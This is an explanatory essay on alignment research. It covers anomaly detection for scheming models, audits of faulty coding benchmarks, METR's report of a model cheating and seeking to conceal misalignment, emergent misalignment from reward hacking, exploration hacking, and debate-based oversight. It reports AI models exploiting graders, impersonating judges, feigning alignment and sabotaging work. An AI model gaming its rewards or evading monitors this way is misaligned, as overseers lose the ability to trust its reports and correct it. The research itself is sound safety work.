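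A detector could use a narrower definition of the usual reason, but Matolcsi expects that to cause many false alarms in unfamiliar situations. He never understood why ARC believed there had to be a definition that would catch the schemer without causing too many false alarms. Filan had raised a similar doubt with Xu. If a model is always waiting for its chance, a high-level enough description of its reasoning will be the same before the chance arrives and when it does.

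Christiano's 2022 argument about the paperclip model offers a reply. On the reference set, the model always decides to be honest, so that decision explains none of the variation in its behaviour. If the decision flips after deployment, the new output departs from the average because of a factor that explained none of the earlier variation. A detector could therefore flag the betrayal even though the model's motive has not changed.

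The reply depends on explanations being detailed enough to include the decision. Filan suggested that "the AI wanted the diamond to appear" might explain why both sensors reported a diamond. Xu answered that a mechanism would have to include how the particular action worked, but he conceded that inferring that something happens because a capable agent wants it seemed like a valid argument.

Matolcsi doubts that explanations can avoid such inferences altogether. He expects to find food in a shop because its staff are competent and stocking the shelves is their job, and he doesn't need to know how the food got there. But "a competent AI wants the cameras to show a diamond" is equally true of an AI that protects the diamond and one that fakes the footage. He did not know how much such reasoning ARC could safely allow.

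Christiano's reply also assumes that the model's decision was fixed across the reference set. If training sometimes rewarded a dishonest answer, the decision varied within that set, and changes of strategy would be among the normal causes of variation. Matolcsi thinks this could happen, because a schemer may commit small, unnoticed acts of subversion during training. A reward that fails to penalize them is wrong on those episodes, even if the developers believe it was right throughout. The ε test might still catch a later betrayal if the betrayal used the same mechanism as the earlier subversion and that subversion was rare enough.

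For a model that never misbehaved in training, Christiano's argument is stronger in principle, because a changed decision is a real difference in what the model computes, even when the motive is the same. But no existing algorithm can find that decision in a large trained network, so Matolcsi's doubt about whether a detector could identify this difference in practice remains unanswered.

### Facts that need no explanation

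An explanation could also miss a schemer if it includes the model's good behaviour as an unexplained fact. A language model completes "Barack" with "Obama" ultimately because of American political history, which no analysis of the network could reconstruct. An explanation therefore has to include the pairing as a fact about the training data, which Matolcsi calls an empirical regularity. He worried that "the model behaves nicely when asked to" might be included in the same way, and he saw no clear way to decide which regularities to accept.

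An algorithm that accepted no fact without an explanation would have the opposite problem. A model may have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without having learned that gravity explains both. An algorithm that tried to connect these facts could use up its budget rediscovering Newton's theory and never reach the parts of the model that matter for deception.

One defender of ARC's approach replied that the search for explanations should run parallel to gradient descent, the algorithm that trains the model. The search would treat a fact as basic only if training did. Since deception is something a model does intentionally, "the model acts deceptively" would not be basic, and the search would have to explain it. Matolcsi answered that he could see why a preference for simplicity produces a good model of the world, but not why it would reliably expose scheming. A search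 that runs parallel to training would also follow the rewards, so it would explain rewarded tampering the same way it explains anything else the model learned.

A 2026 comment gave Matolcsi a bolder reply. It was almost certainly by Christiano, since the commenter mentions being back at ARC and Christiano returned that year. He wrote that ARC had previously been willing to accept some logical facts without explanation, such as a queen in chess being worth nine pawns. This was worrying because someone could ask why the model's honesty should not be accepted in the same way. ARC now aims to explain everything that happens in a purely computational system. For example, it should be able to calculate how much losing its queen reduces a chess model's chance of beating a particular opponent, more accurately than by playing out a number of games. ARC would take as given only facts about data from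 an unknown source, and it wants those facts to be as simple as possible.

By this standard, "the model always behaves nicely" is far too complicated to accept as a fact about the data. It would mean that the data contains only inputs on which this particular model behaves well, and stating that would take about as much information as describing the model itself. By contrast, a tiny set of the model's parameters is enough to represent "Obama" following "Barack". The explanation would assume many such small facts and derive the model's good behaviour from them and from its internal mechanisms.

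This is a convincing answer to the worry about taking good behaviour for granted, if ARC can find the explanations, but ARC has not yet tested it. The comment defers the question until ARC can explain networks in purely computational settings, although an ARC researcher had earlier agreed with Matolcsi that no realistic application could avoid it.

The answer also assumes that the behaviour was good. If the reward was wrong, a preference for simple facts could make matters worse. "The grader gives full marks whenever a diamond is on the screen" is a simple fact about the model's surroundings, much more like "Obama" following "Barack" than a description of a whole network. An explanation could start from that fact, add the model's skill at placing photographs, and derive the high reward with every step correct and nothing left to explain.

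In an overview for ARC, Winer trusts the data except where there are fears of data poisoning, in which somebody plants misleading examples. A faulty grader can mislead developers without an attacker. If fooling the grader is easier than guarding the diamond, training will produce more and more episodes in which the model fools it. Those episodes earn full reward, so developers who choose their reference set by reward will select them as examples of good behaviour.

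## How often training rewards are wrong, and what models learn from them

Nobody outside the companies that train frontier models knows how often the training rewards are wrong. The closest public evidence comes from audits of coding benchmarks, which show how hard it is to write correct tests. Developers use benchmarks to measure models, not to train them, so this evidence applies to training only by analogy. But many coding rewards, like these benchmarks, come from a program that runs tests on the model's code and returns a pass or a fail.

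### Passing and failing for the wrong reasons

Each problem in SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, comes from a real issue reported in an open-source Python project. The model changes the code to resolve the issue and succeeds only if every test passes, but it can't see the tests. In 2024, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 problems from the original set, found many of them faulty, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

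That review missed many faulty problems. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a second check of 138 of the 500 problems, in which at least six software engineers examined each one. They found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4 percent). The rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower, because OpenAI picked problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts, and a faulty test is one reason for failing. But even if the other 362 problems were all sound, 16 percent of the benchmark would be faulty after experts had already cleaned it.

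Most of these flaws cause the tests to reject correct solutions. In 35.5 percent of the audited problems, the tests required an implementation detail that the description never mentioned. For example, one set of tests imports a function called get_annotation, so a working fix fails unless the model uses that name. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for functionality that the description left out, such as when the description covered one bug and the tests covered three.

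OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, then audited that as well and withdrew its recommendation in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents working under a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4 percent of the benchmark), and human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1 percent). The problem the engineers cited most often was tests that checked too little of the requested feature, so that an incomplete fix could pass. They found this in 9.4 percent of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents found it in 4.1 percent.

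By then the best models passed 80.3 percent of the tasks, or about 587, up from 23.3 percent eight months earlier. If the engineers were right that only 482 tasks are sound, at least 105 of those passes were on broken tasks. By the agents' count, at least 56 were. Some of these passes may be incomplete fixes that weak tests accepted, and others may come from guessing or remembering a detail that the task description left out. On the older benchmark, GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its reasoning drew on the software's release notes. Rewarding passes like these in training would reinforce guessing and recall along with programming.

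### Errors a model can learn

The harm from wrong rewards depends less on how often they occur than on whether the model can learn to cause them. Suppose a grader gives 1 for success and 0 for failure, but swaps the two at random with probability p. Success then receives 1 − p on average and failure receives p. The difference, 1 − 2p, is positive whenever p is below one half. If 10 percent of rewards are swapped, success still averages 0.9 and failure 0.1, so training is slower and noisier but pushes the model in the right direction.

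A systematic error favours the same kind of output every time. Suppose that in the vault, honest guarding saves the diamond on 60 percent of the nights when the model tries it, and the model starts out using a photograph on 1 percent of nights. After each round, the developers train the model to imitate what it did on rewarded nights, so a strategy's share grows or shrinks according to how often it earns the reward.

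One grader opens the vault each morning but records the wrong result at random 10 percent of the time. Honest guarding succeeds on 60 percent of nights, so it earns the reward on 58 percent (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1), while the photograph earns it on 10 percent. Another grader watches the camera footage, judges every honest night correctly, and accepts 95 percent of photographs.

| Rounds of training | Share of photographs with the error-prone inspector | Share of photographs with the camera |
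|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 5 | under 0.001% | 9% |
| 10 | under 0.001% | 50% |
| 20 | under 0.001% | 99% |

At the start, the camera gives the wrong reward on fewer than 1 percent of nights, making it about ten times as accurate as the inspector. After 20 rounds, it is wrong on about 94 percent of them. An error rate that developers measure before training can therefore be a poor predictor of the rate after a model has trained against the grader.

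Real graders make both random and systematic errors. A tired reviewer who clicks the wrong button adds noise, while one who prefers confident answers rewards a pattern the model can learn. A test that demands an unguessable function name is wrong in the same way each time, but if every attempt fails it, training has no successful attempt to reinforce. A weak test that accepts the same incomplete fix every time is more dangerous because training can reinforce that fix. Such systematic errors also matter more than random ones for an explanation-based detector, since random errors have no common mechanism, whereas a systematic error can become part of the explanation the detector treats as normal.

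### Models that exploit their graders

The faults in SWE-bench would exist even if no model tried to exploit them. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, found deliberate exploitation when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR was estimating the model's time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. It counted an attempt as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy that the task disallowed. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another it included exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

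METR's standard practice is to mark such attempts as failures, which gave an estimate of 11.3 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes raised the estimate to more than 270 hours. Discarding them gave an estimate of 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, but left no data on several of the most informative long tasks. METR does not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement.

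The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, entirely because of how the grader treats cheating. METR checked for cheating and could decide how to treat it. A company that used the same tasks for training without that check would have given the model full reward for reading the answers. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. It adds that the wording of prompts and tasks can influence the rate, so the rate does not reflect only what the model learned in training.

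METR found some reassurance in how openly the model misbehaved. OpenAI had avoided training against the model's written reasoning, which reduces the pressure on a model to hide its intentions, and had shared incidents from internal use. A later model that cheated less would be harder to interpret, because it might have stopped cheating or only learned to avoid detection. The reported incidents already included attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misalignment. (OpenAI's legal and communications team had to approve METR's post, though METR says that it changed none of its conclusions as a result.)

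### When people are the graders

Where no test can settle whether an answer is right, developers often rely on people's judgement. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked whether ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback would teach models to persuade people of wrong answers. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answer, and another wrote short programs. The team recruited 35 people, who had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students, who had ten minutes to judge each program.

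The training made people approve more of the models' work but barely improved its correctness. The students accepted 29.6 percent of wrong programs before the training and 47.9 percent after it. For wrong answers about the passages, acceptance rose from 41.0 to 65.1 percent when the reward imitated ratings made for that task, and from 46.7 to 70.2 percent when it imitated general preferences between chatbots. The models cited invented evidence and argued more consistently for false conclusions. Models trained on the true answers misled people far less.

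Later work has weakened this result considerably. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and found that the reward model was never given the passage the question was about, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. The model in training received only the opening of each passage, which was too little to determine the answer for about 86 to 88 percent of questions. It could hardly have learned to be correct, and when they retrained it, it chose the same answer letter about 98 percent of the time.

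They then repaired one of the three experiments by using full passages, a newer model and reasoning before each answer. Accuracy rose during training from 49 to 72 percent, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the reward hacking did not return, so the original result may also have depended on the older model.

 

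Chandna, Fluri and Carroll did not repeat the study with human judges. They do not dispute the general risk, and they note that production systems optimised for feedback from users have learned to mislead those users. But the 2024 percentages cannot be used as an estimate for a well-built training run, because the grader in the original experiment could not check whether an answer was correct. When the repaired experiment let the grader check answers against the passage, being right became a good way to earn the reward.

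Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the misleading outputs with a probe, a small classifier applied to a model's internal activity. The same kind of probe had detected flawed code from a model with a planted backdoor almost perfectly, but it did little better than guessing on their models. The faults in their set-up make this result hard to generalise. It is still a reason for caution about Christiano's proposal to test anomaly detectors on planted backdoors, because detectors that pass that test may still miss faults that training produces by accident.

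### What wrong rewards teach

A model that learns to exploit one grader may learn only that exploit or may learn to look for exploits in general. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes how repeated training against imperfect graders can turn a local shortcut into a habit that carries over to new tasks. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* gives some direct evidence from coding problems with 26 kinds of exploitable grader. After fine-tuning on some of the exploits, OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models used unfamiliar exploits more often, whether or not they were asked to. Alibaba's Qwen models did so only when explicitly asked.

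In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a more worrying kind of spread, from cheating on coding tests to misbehavior that no reward had encouraged. They taught models about several ways to cheat, by describing them in the prompt or by training on synthetic documents. One trick was to end the program with a success code before the tests could run. They then applied reinforcement learning in real Anthropic training environments that were vulnerable to these tricks. The models learned to cheat, and afterwards they also pretended to share their developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged work.

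Researchers call this emergent misalignment, meaning that training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour produces much broader bad behaviour. The Anthropic team found three remedies that helped, including preventing the cheating and training further on human feedback, though the success of that training depended on its variety. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that safety training on chat-like prompts removed the misbehaviour from chat-like tests, but up to 70 percent of it remained on some tests where the model acted as an agent.

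The third remedy, inoculation prompting, keeps the faulty reward but uses a training prompt that tells the model cheating is acceptable. The model can then learn to cheat without becoming the kind of model that defies its developers. This cut the broader misalignment by 75 to 90 percent, and Anthropic has begun to use it in training Claude. However, it does not clean a reference set, because the model still cheats in training and earns rewards for it.

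Dubiński and colleagues doubt that such remedies remove the problem completely. In one experiment they fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20 percent of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. But when they changed a remark about being bored on a road trip to one about a fishing trip, 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned. In another experiment, they mixed insecure code into ordinary chat data. With 20 percent insecure code, GPT-4o looked almost perfectly aligned until they asked it to format its answers as code, and then 22.3 percent were misaligned.

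Inoculation left similar triggers. In a test where GPT-4.1 learned to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, repeating the inoculation prompt after training produced misaligned answers 21.6 percent of the time if another model had written the training examples, and 11.6 percent if GPT-4.1 had written them. Including written reasoning in the training data also reduced the effect in a different model. Anthropic's reinforcement learning is closer to training on a model's own examples and written reasoning, which may explain why inoculation worked better there. These were small fine-tuning experiments, and the team did not test reinforcement learning.

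If the pattern holds in larger training runs, a wrong reward can also cause a failure of robustness, in which the model behaves well on standard tests but badly when some cue from its training reappears. Low probability estimation is meant to find rare failures of this sort. An anomaly detector might treat the rewarded cheating as normal but still flag the sabotage, which no reward had reinforced, unless both came from the same underlying tendency.

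A replication published in March 2026 makes the Anthropic result look less general. A team at the UK's AI Security Institute trained open models with 7 to 120 billion parameters on programming tasks vulnerable to the same tricks. When the prompt described the tricks, every model learned to cheat under most of the training settings. The broader misalignment was inconsistent. The most misaligned models trained with those prompts had average misalignment rates of 4 to 6.4 percent across the tests. One small model trained on synthetic documents reached 12.8 percent, mostly because it chose to frame a colleague in 65 percent of runs of one test.

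In the replication, two of the four models became more misaligned after reading the documents about cheating, before any reinforcement learning, whereas the Anthropic team had seen no such increase. Some of the later misbehaviour may therefore come from the documents and not from the rewards. Inoculation gave no clear benefit, though misalignment was so low that the comparison is weak. The replication team also used a stricter standard for what counted as misaligned, which would lower its rates relative to Anthropic's.

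Earlier work at OpenAI suggests that such differences depend partly on what the reward favours. Reinforcement learning with a grader that favoured bad advice produced broad misalignment, but reward hacking on real coding tasks did not. Cheating has therefore spread to general misbehaviour in at least one company's training environments, but this spread has not yet been shown to follow reliably from wrong rewards. The narrower finding that models learn to cheat when cheating is rewarded has been much more consistent.

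### The missing error rate

None of this evidence establishes what share of rewarded episodes in a frontier training run didn't deserve the reward. The benchmark audits count faulty tasks, but a model may solve a task honestly even when the tests would have accepted a worse solution. METR counted only the cheating it detected on its own tasks. The experiments on emergent misalignment used environments that the researchers knew were exploitable.

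Christiano's ε test can leave bad mechanisms out of an explanation only if they are rare, so it depends heavily on how often rewards are wrong. In the worked example, the limit was 0.05 percent of episodes. In SWE-Bench Pro, the tests were too weak for between 4.1 and 9.4 percent of tasks. If incomplete fixes of one kind made up even 2 percent of the rewarded episodes on such a benchmark, and so of the reference set, they would reach the level at which the example's limit failed.

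A company could estimate how often its training rewards are wrong by regrading a random sample of rewarded episodes, from early and late in training, with much more care. The estimate would include only the errors the second grader could recognise. If the model had learned to produce work that fooled both graders, the measured rate would fall as the true rate rose. METR notes that outsiders could not check for this kind of evasion without deep access to a company's internal systems.

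## Scalable oversight as a source of correct rewards

When a model knows more than any of its graders, regrading its work with extra time and care may not be enough. Scalable oversight is a family of methods for helping a weaker judge evaluate a stronger system's work correctly. Many use a second AI system, about as capable as the first, to point out problems to the judge. If this worked, developers could correctly reward work that no unaided person could assess.

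### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a game for two AI agents and a human judge. Both agents see a question and state an answer, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge reads the exchange and decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and developers train both agents to win. After training, users can take an agent's opening answer and skip the debate, because the agent should have learned to give answers it can defend.

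Suppose the question in the vault example is whether last night's plan kept the diamond safe. One agent, Alice, says yes and cites the footage. The other, Bob, replies that the lamps flickered at 2:14 but the reflections on the diamond did not. The judge would not have noticed this in eight hours of video, but can check a few frames in a minute. If Bob is right, Alice loses, and training steers her away from plans that use a photograph to fool the camera.

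Debate relies on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can establish whether this holds in a given setting. They compare debate to the board game Go. A novice cannot tell whether a professional's move is good, but can count the score once two professionals have finished the game. The best move depends on a huge tree of possible continuations. A single game follows only one path through the tree, but it is evidence about the rest because strong players chose that path.

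Counting prime numbers shows how much more a judge could check with the help of a debate. Suppose Alice claims there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. She must also say how many primes there are up to 50. If she correctly says 15, she is committed to 11 between 51 and 100, where there are only 10. Bob points to that half, Alice has to split it again, and after at most seven halvings she is defending a false claim about a single number, which the judge can check. Counting the primes up to 2^n this way takes about n rounds, while checking every number would take about 2^n steps.

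Irving and colleagues prove a formal version of this. A judge limited to a polynomial amount of work, which grows fairly slowly with the size of the question, can check answers that come with a short proof. With perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, which is believed to be much larger.

The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, but the paper's one experiment was small. Two agents argued over the identity of a handwritten digit by revealing a few of the image's pixels to a simple classifier, which acted as the judge. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 percent with six pixels, and from 48.2 to 85.2 percent with four.

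### Flaws that neither debater can find

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) tried debate with people in every role and found many ways to cheat. For example, a debater could make an ambiguous statement and later claim whichever meaning was convenient. They dealt with this by letting the opponent question a copy of the debater saved at the time of the statement, so the copy would not know how the debate had gone since. But they had no remedy for obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong but neither can find the faulty step.

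In the prime-counting debate, Bob won because he knew which half contained the lie. Suppose instead that they debate whether a particular number with more than 600 digits is prime. A fast test shows that it isn't, without revealing its factors. Alice claims that it is prime, divides the possible factors into two ranges and says that neither contains one. Bob knows that she is wrong about at least one range, but he would have to factor the number to know which, and nobody can do that in a reasonable time. If he guesses at each step, his chance of still being in a range that contains a factor after ten halvings is only about 1 in 1,024.

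Barnes and Christiano don't expect this trick to defeat debate, since a judge could learn to distrust it. They worried more about physics questions, where dishonest arguments of this kind looked much like honest ones. A debater could build such an argument by repeatedly choosing subclaims that sounded honest and supported the answer, but that would be true only about half the time if the answer were wrong. An honest debater may also need a long argument in which one error would be fatal, and the opponent can always say it must contain a mistake somewhere. Any step the judge checks will be right if it comes from the honest argument, and almost always right if it comes from the obfuscated one.

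They concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough for random checks to find a flaw, or robust enough that it would take many flaws to overturn it. They believe many important decisions have no such argument. Obfuscation is also a serious problem for training because the error is systematic, and a model that wins by obfuscating will learn to do it more often.

### Paying for errors in the estimates

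*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) removes the requirement that Bob find the flaw. Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each. Alice then picks a subclaim she thinks Bob has misjudged, says whether his probability is too high or too low, and breaks that subclaim down in turn. Each round compares Bob's previous estimate with the probability his new estimates imply, and a human judge decides the final subclaim. Alice gains in proportion to Bob's error if she named its direction correctly, and loses if she got it wrong.

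Suppose Alice splits a false claim into six subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob can tell which. Bob gives each a 1/6 chance of being false. Alice will probably choose a true one, so Bob is wrong by only 1/6. If she does the same in the next round, his error there is at most 1/36. Alice gains very little by obfuscating, because she can't locate the flaw either.

Honest arguments also have to survive this treatment, which they do only if they are stable. An argument has stability ρ if, when each subclaim is changed from its true value with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. Suppose six people inspect the vault, all correctly report a diamond, and the conclusion requires a majority. If each report had a 1 percent chance of being changed, the conclusion could change at most 2 percent of the time, so ρ is 2. In a chain of six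 steps that must all be right, the conclusion could change up to 6 percent of the time, so ρ is 6.

The main theorem has two halves. Let d be the depth of the debate, meaning the number of times Alice breaks a claim down. If Alice knows the answers to all the subclaims and her argument is stable, she can earn an average of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does. And whatever strategy she uses, some Bob can hold her average to

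(share of questions she answers correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η

where η is a margin that shrinks as Bob uses more computation. With ρ = 2 and d = 3, an honest Alice earns at least 1/16, or 0.0625. If she lies on a fifth of the questions, she earns at most 0.05 + η. As long as η is below 0.0125, honesty pays better.

Stability matters because Bob can be dishonest too. Suppose Alice's claim is true and depends on all six steps of a chain, but Bob gives it a 40 percent chance. He can defend this estimate by giving each step a 90 percent chance and saying that no two would fail together, so there is a 60 percent chance that one of them has failed. He is then wrong by only 10 points about each step. If each step depends on six more, he needs errors of less than 2 points at the next level. By the time a human looks, his estimates are almost right, and Alice can win very little by exposing them. With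 the six inspectors, he would have to be wrong by at least 30 points about one of them to defend the same 40 percent.

Formally, the chain still has a stability of 6, but Alice's guaranteed reward at d = 3 falls from 1/16 to 1/1,296, and training would need many more debates to learn from it. The protocol therefore tends to reject true claims that depend on long, delicate arguments. The half of the theorem that limits a dishonest Alice holds without stability, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe stability as a requirement for usefulness and not for safety. But a model trained on this reward has little reason to make true claims that need such arguments.

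The theorem has other limits. Bob's computation grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each round, and that factor is 262,144 for six subclaims. The proof shows that a good enough Bob exists, but its procedure for constructing him requires the right answers at every step, and computing them would take exponential time. Developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds an estimator about as good. The theorem also treats the human judge's decision on the last subclaim as the truth. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem caused by the earlier definition of stability.

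### A safety case that assumes correct rewards

A safety case is an organised, evidence-backed argument that a particular use of a system is safe. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK's AI Security Institute, sets out what such an argument would need if it relied on debate. The sketch covers a hypothetical, slightly superhuman AI that does research inside an AI company. Developers send questions to an offline datacentre, the agent works for perhaps 12 hours and returns something like a research paper, and the developers then reset the datacentre. The main fear is that the agent will sabotage the research, for example by faking results. The team does not think anyone could make a strong safety case of this kind today.

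Their first claim is that training has taught the model to play the debate game about as well as it can. The obvious threat to this claim is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a high-reward strategy so that training never reinforces it. For example, a critic might never try a good counterargument, to keep it hidden from people. Developers would need an exploration guarantee, which is evidence that the model isn't missing much reward, but nobody knows how to obtain one. Among other things, the team suggests using ARC's heuristic explanations to determine whether training has converged because the model plays well or because it stopped exploring. Debate might therefore need help from explanations to supply a trustworthy reward. If the reward is wrong, more exploration may only help the model find better ways to exploit it.

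The second claim, that a model that plays debate well is mostly correct, is where the argument assumes correct rewards. Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary procedure, far too large to run, that follows every possible argument and counterargument and asks a simulated human judge to decide each one. Debate has to reach nearly the same conclusions as this procedure, and those conclusions have to be true. This requires that people make no serious systematic mistakes, that the simulated judge imitate them accurately, and that small errors not change the outcome. Buhl and colleagues leave the evidence for the last condition, stability, blank. They also explain that false claims can survive when a debater uses the same word in different senses in different subclaims, which prover-estimator debate doesn't prevent.

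The third claim is that the error rate stays low after deployment. The developers would keep holding a debate about every answer or action and retrain the model every k steps. Training would then continue throughout deployment, so there would be no period after training in which a model could carry out a plan to misbehave. This protects against errors in new situations only if debate still gives correct rewards in them.

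The fourth claim is that the remaining errors cannot add up to an unacceptable outcome. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent takes 1,000 actions in each run, that 0.1 percent of them are bad, and that sabotage requires ten bad actions. If bad actions occur independently, only about one run in nine million will contain ten or more. But an agent that behaves perfectly in nine runs and takes ten bad actions in the tenth has the same error rate. Resetting the datacentre stops one run from building on another, but an agent could sabotage a tenth of its runs at random without remembering the others. The plan's other defence is to hold several debates about each finished paper and use the paper only if it passes all of them, but the judge could make the same mistake every time.

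*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes alignment safety cases more broadly because researchers have tended to construct them after development to justify deployment, whereas engineers in established safety-critical industries use them throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. The debate sketch partly avoids this criticism because it specifies how developers would train the model and continue to supervise it.

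### Where a small error rate is good enough

The fourth claim depends on a distinction Christiano drew in *low stakes alignment* (2021). He wanted to work on finding a good training objective, which he roughly equated with outer alignment, without also ensuring that models pursue it robustly. He therefore focused on the low-stakes setting, where a small number of decisions cannot do much damage. If a model in this setting misbehaves in an unfamiliar situation, developers can notice, correct the reward if necessary, and train the behaviour away before the losses become serious.

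Buhl and colleagues formalize low stakes using h, the largest loss a single decision can cause, and k, the number of decisions made before retraining. A setting is low-stakes if h × k is small compared with everything at stake. With a perfect training objective, the total loss over T decisions, relative to an aligned system, is at most on the order of hk√T. If the reward fails to correct the model's mistakes on a fraction ε of decisions, the bound grows by about hεT.

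Only the first term shrinks over time. Suppose a bad decision costs at most $1, retraining happens every 10 decisions, and ε is 0.1 percent. Ignoring constant factors, the first term is about one cent per decision over a million decisions and a hundredth of a cent over ten billion, while the second stays at a tenth of a cent. Continued training can therefore make up for poor robustness, but not for a wrong reward. A company that guards thousands of insured diamonds could tolerate that loss.

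Now suppose the vault contains a dangerous virus. One lapse could kill millions of people, and a model retrained every 10 decisions could make ten such mistakes before anyone corrected it. A low average error rate provides no protection if one of the errors is such a lapse. Buhl and colleagues say that two of their claims fail here, because developers can't rely on retraining and a few errors are enough to cause a catastrophe.

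Explanation-based methods would have to take over at this point. Developers would use low probability estimation to try to show in advance that the model is extremely unlikely to release the virus, and an anomaly detector to try to stop the model when it behaved well on camera for a new reason. Overseers would still have to judge any cases the detector flagged.

Whether a setting is low-stakes depends on what the AI can affect, so developers can sometimes keep the stakes low by restricting its access. Buhl and colleagues hope that early, carefully contained systems could do useful alignment research under these conditions, but they doubt that the low-stakes assumption will hold for the most dangerous superhuman systems. For those, they suggest that the model might propose many candidate actions and use debate to reject bad ones before it acts. This would reduce the error rate, but a catastrophic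 action could still get through. They also think human judges may be less likely to miss the worst errors than trivial ones. That would help a great deal, but a model trying to cause serious harm would have a strong incentive to make the harm look trivial.

### Debate as a training reward

Most early experiments measured whether a debate helped a judge choose the right answer. It often did when the debaters could quote from a passage the judge couldn't see. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, a 2024 paper led by Zachary Kenton, tested weaker AI judges on mathematics, coding, logic and images, and found mixed results when the judge had the same information as the debaters. Debate usually compared well with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer, but it didn't consistently beat having the judge answer alone.

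*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) compared four oversight games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in strength between the overseer and the system, according to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026). But in all four games, success became less likely as the system grew stronger.

Elasky and colleagues then tested whether debate would give more accurate reward labels. A stronger model proposed a solution to a coding or logic problem, a critic of equal strength agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. They compared this with consultancy, in which the proposer defended its solution unopposed. Their measure, macro-F1, gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies correct and incorrect solutions.

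| Stronger model | Weaker judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points (not significant) |

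In the three successful pairs, the judges wrongly accepted bad solutions 7.3 to 10 percentage points less often, and rejected good ones about as often as before. Reducing wrong acceptances is more valuable than reducing wrong rejections because training reinforces whatever the judge accepts. A single critique provided most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at recognising errors and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Elasky and colleagues treat this explanation as a hypothesis because they had only five pairs.

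Labels that are accurate on a fixed set of answers may become less accurate once a model is trained to win favorable ones. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model in the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on difficult mathematics problems, with a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as an unchanging judge. In the baseline, the judge saw only the model's solution. In the debate version, the same model also learned to play a critic. The judge voted eight times on each solution, the solver's reward was the share of votes it won, and the critic received the rest. The team used the known correct answers only for measurement.

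In the baseline, the reward rose while accuracy eventually fell. The solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or the critic, and by 30 percent of the way through training it did so in about 90 percent of cases. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the judge's decisions stayed accurate for much longer and the solver kept its gains. The solver's best accuracy was 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent for the baseline and 77.3 percent for a model rewarded according to the true answers, so debate closed about 45 percent of the gap. Preventing the later decline may matter more, because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

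The critic was harder to control. In early trials it wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. The team limited critiques to 50 to 150 words, and thinks that without some such restriction, debate training will probably lead to exploitation of the judge. One set of instructions told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but the critic learned to nitpick them because the reward favoured attacks. When the team weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its answers to 50 words, the critic often invented quotations. Giving the solver a chance to reply helped the weakened judge considerably.

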